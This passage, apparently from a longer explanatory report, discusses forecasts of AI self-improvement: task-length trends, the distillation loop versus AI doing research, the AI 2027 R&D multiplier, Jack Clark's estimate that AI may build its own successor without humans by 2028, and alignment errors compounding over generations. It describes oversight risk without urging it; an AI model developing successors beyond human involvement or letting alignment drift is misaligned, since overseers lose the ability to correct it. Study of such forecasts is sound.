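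| 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.3 |
| 2025 | about 6 hours | 3.2 |

Progress was close to constant when measured in doublings, which is consistent with an optimistic forecast. But the figures combine the effects of the distillation loop with those of larger computing budgets, new algorithms and human-written data. The loop's contribution could have been shrinking while the others grew, in which case the trend would continue only as long as developers could keep increasing the other inputs.

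Forecasters could also read the same improvement as slowing down or speeding up, depending on the scale they use. Gains on a test with a maximum score of 100% must eventually shrink, even if the model's underlying ability keeps growing at the same rate. Task length has no such limit, and if it doubles at a steady rate, each year adds far more hours than the last.

### Models that do research

Models can also speed up AI development by doing research, such as writing code, running experiments or proposing a better training algorithm. Forecasters often discuss this together with the distillation loop, but the mechanism is different. In distillation, the successor trains on the earlier model's outputs, such as a million worked solutions, whereas it could benefit from a faster training method without training on anything the earlier model wrote.

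*AI 2027* measures the research effect with a separate number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, Agent-3 raises the multiplier to about 4. The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, which *AI 2027* puts at about half of current AI progress. Growth in computing power provides the rest. Quadrupling the algorithmic half and leaving the other unchanged would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast.

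Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He bases this mainly on AI's engineering skill. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of 2.9 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Clark thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that progress may not require them because most of it comes from patient engineering.

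His evidence includes one test that involves both loops, PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent must improve a small open model by training it further. By April 2026 the best agents had scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human teams had trained. An agent might use distillation, but the test measures how well it runs the training, whether or not it wrote any of the training text.

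Anthropic also treats research assistance as a separate question. Its system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model improved more than the earlier trend predicted, but attributes this to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic concluded that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The finding doesn't rule out an important role for synthetic data, because people can build a distillation pipeline without AI doing the research.

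InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) notes that METR published an outside assessment in November of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

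AI systems that do research could strengthen the distillation loop by building better verifiers or making each round cheaper. A better student could then become a better researcher. Forecasters who model both effects have to avoid counting the same improvement twice, once as a better teacher and again as faster research. Errors can also build up in either process. In Clark's example, an alignment method is 99.9% accurate in each generation. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500.
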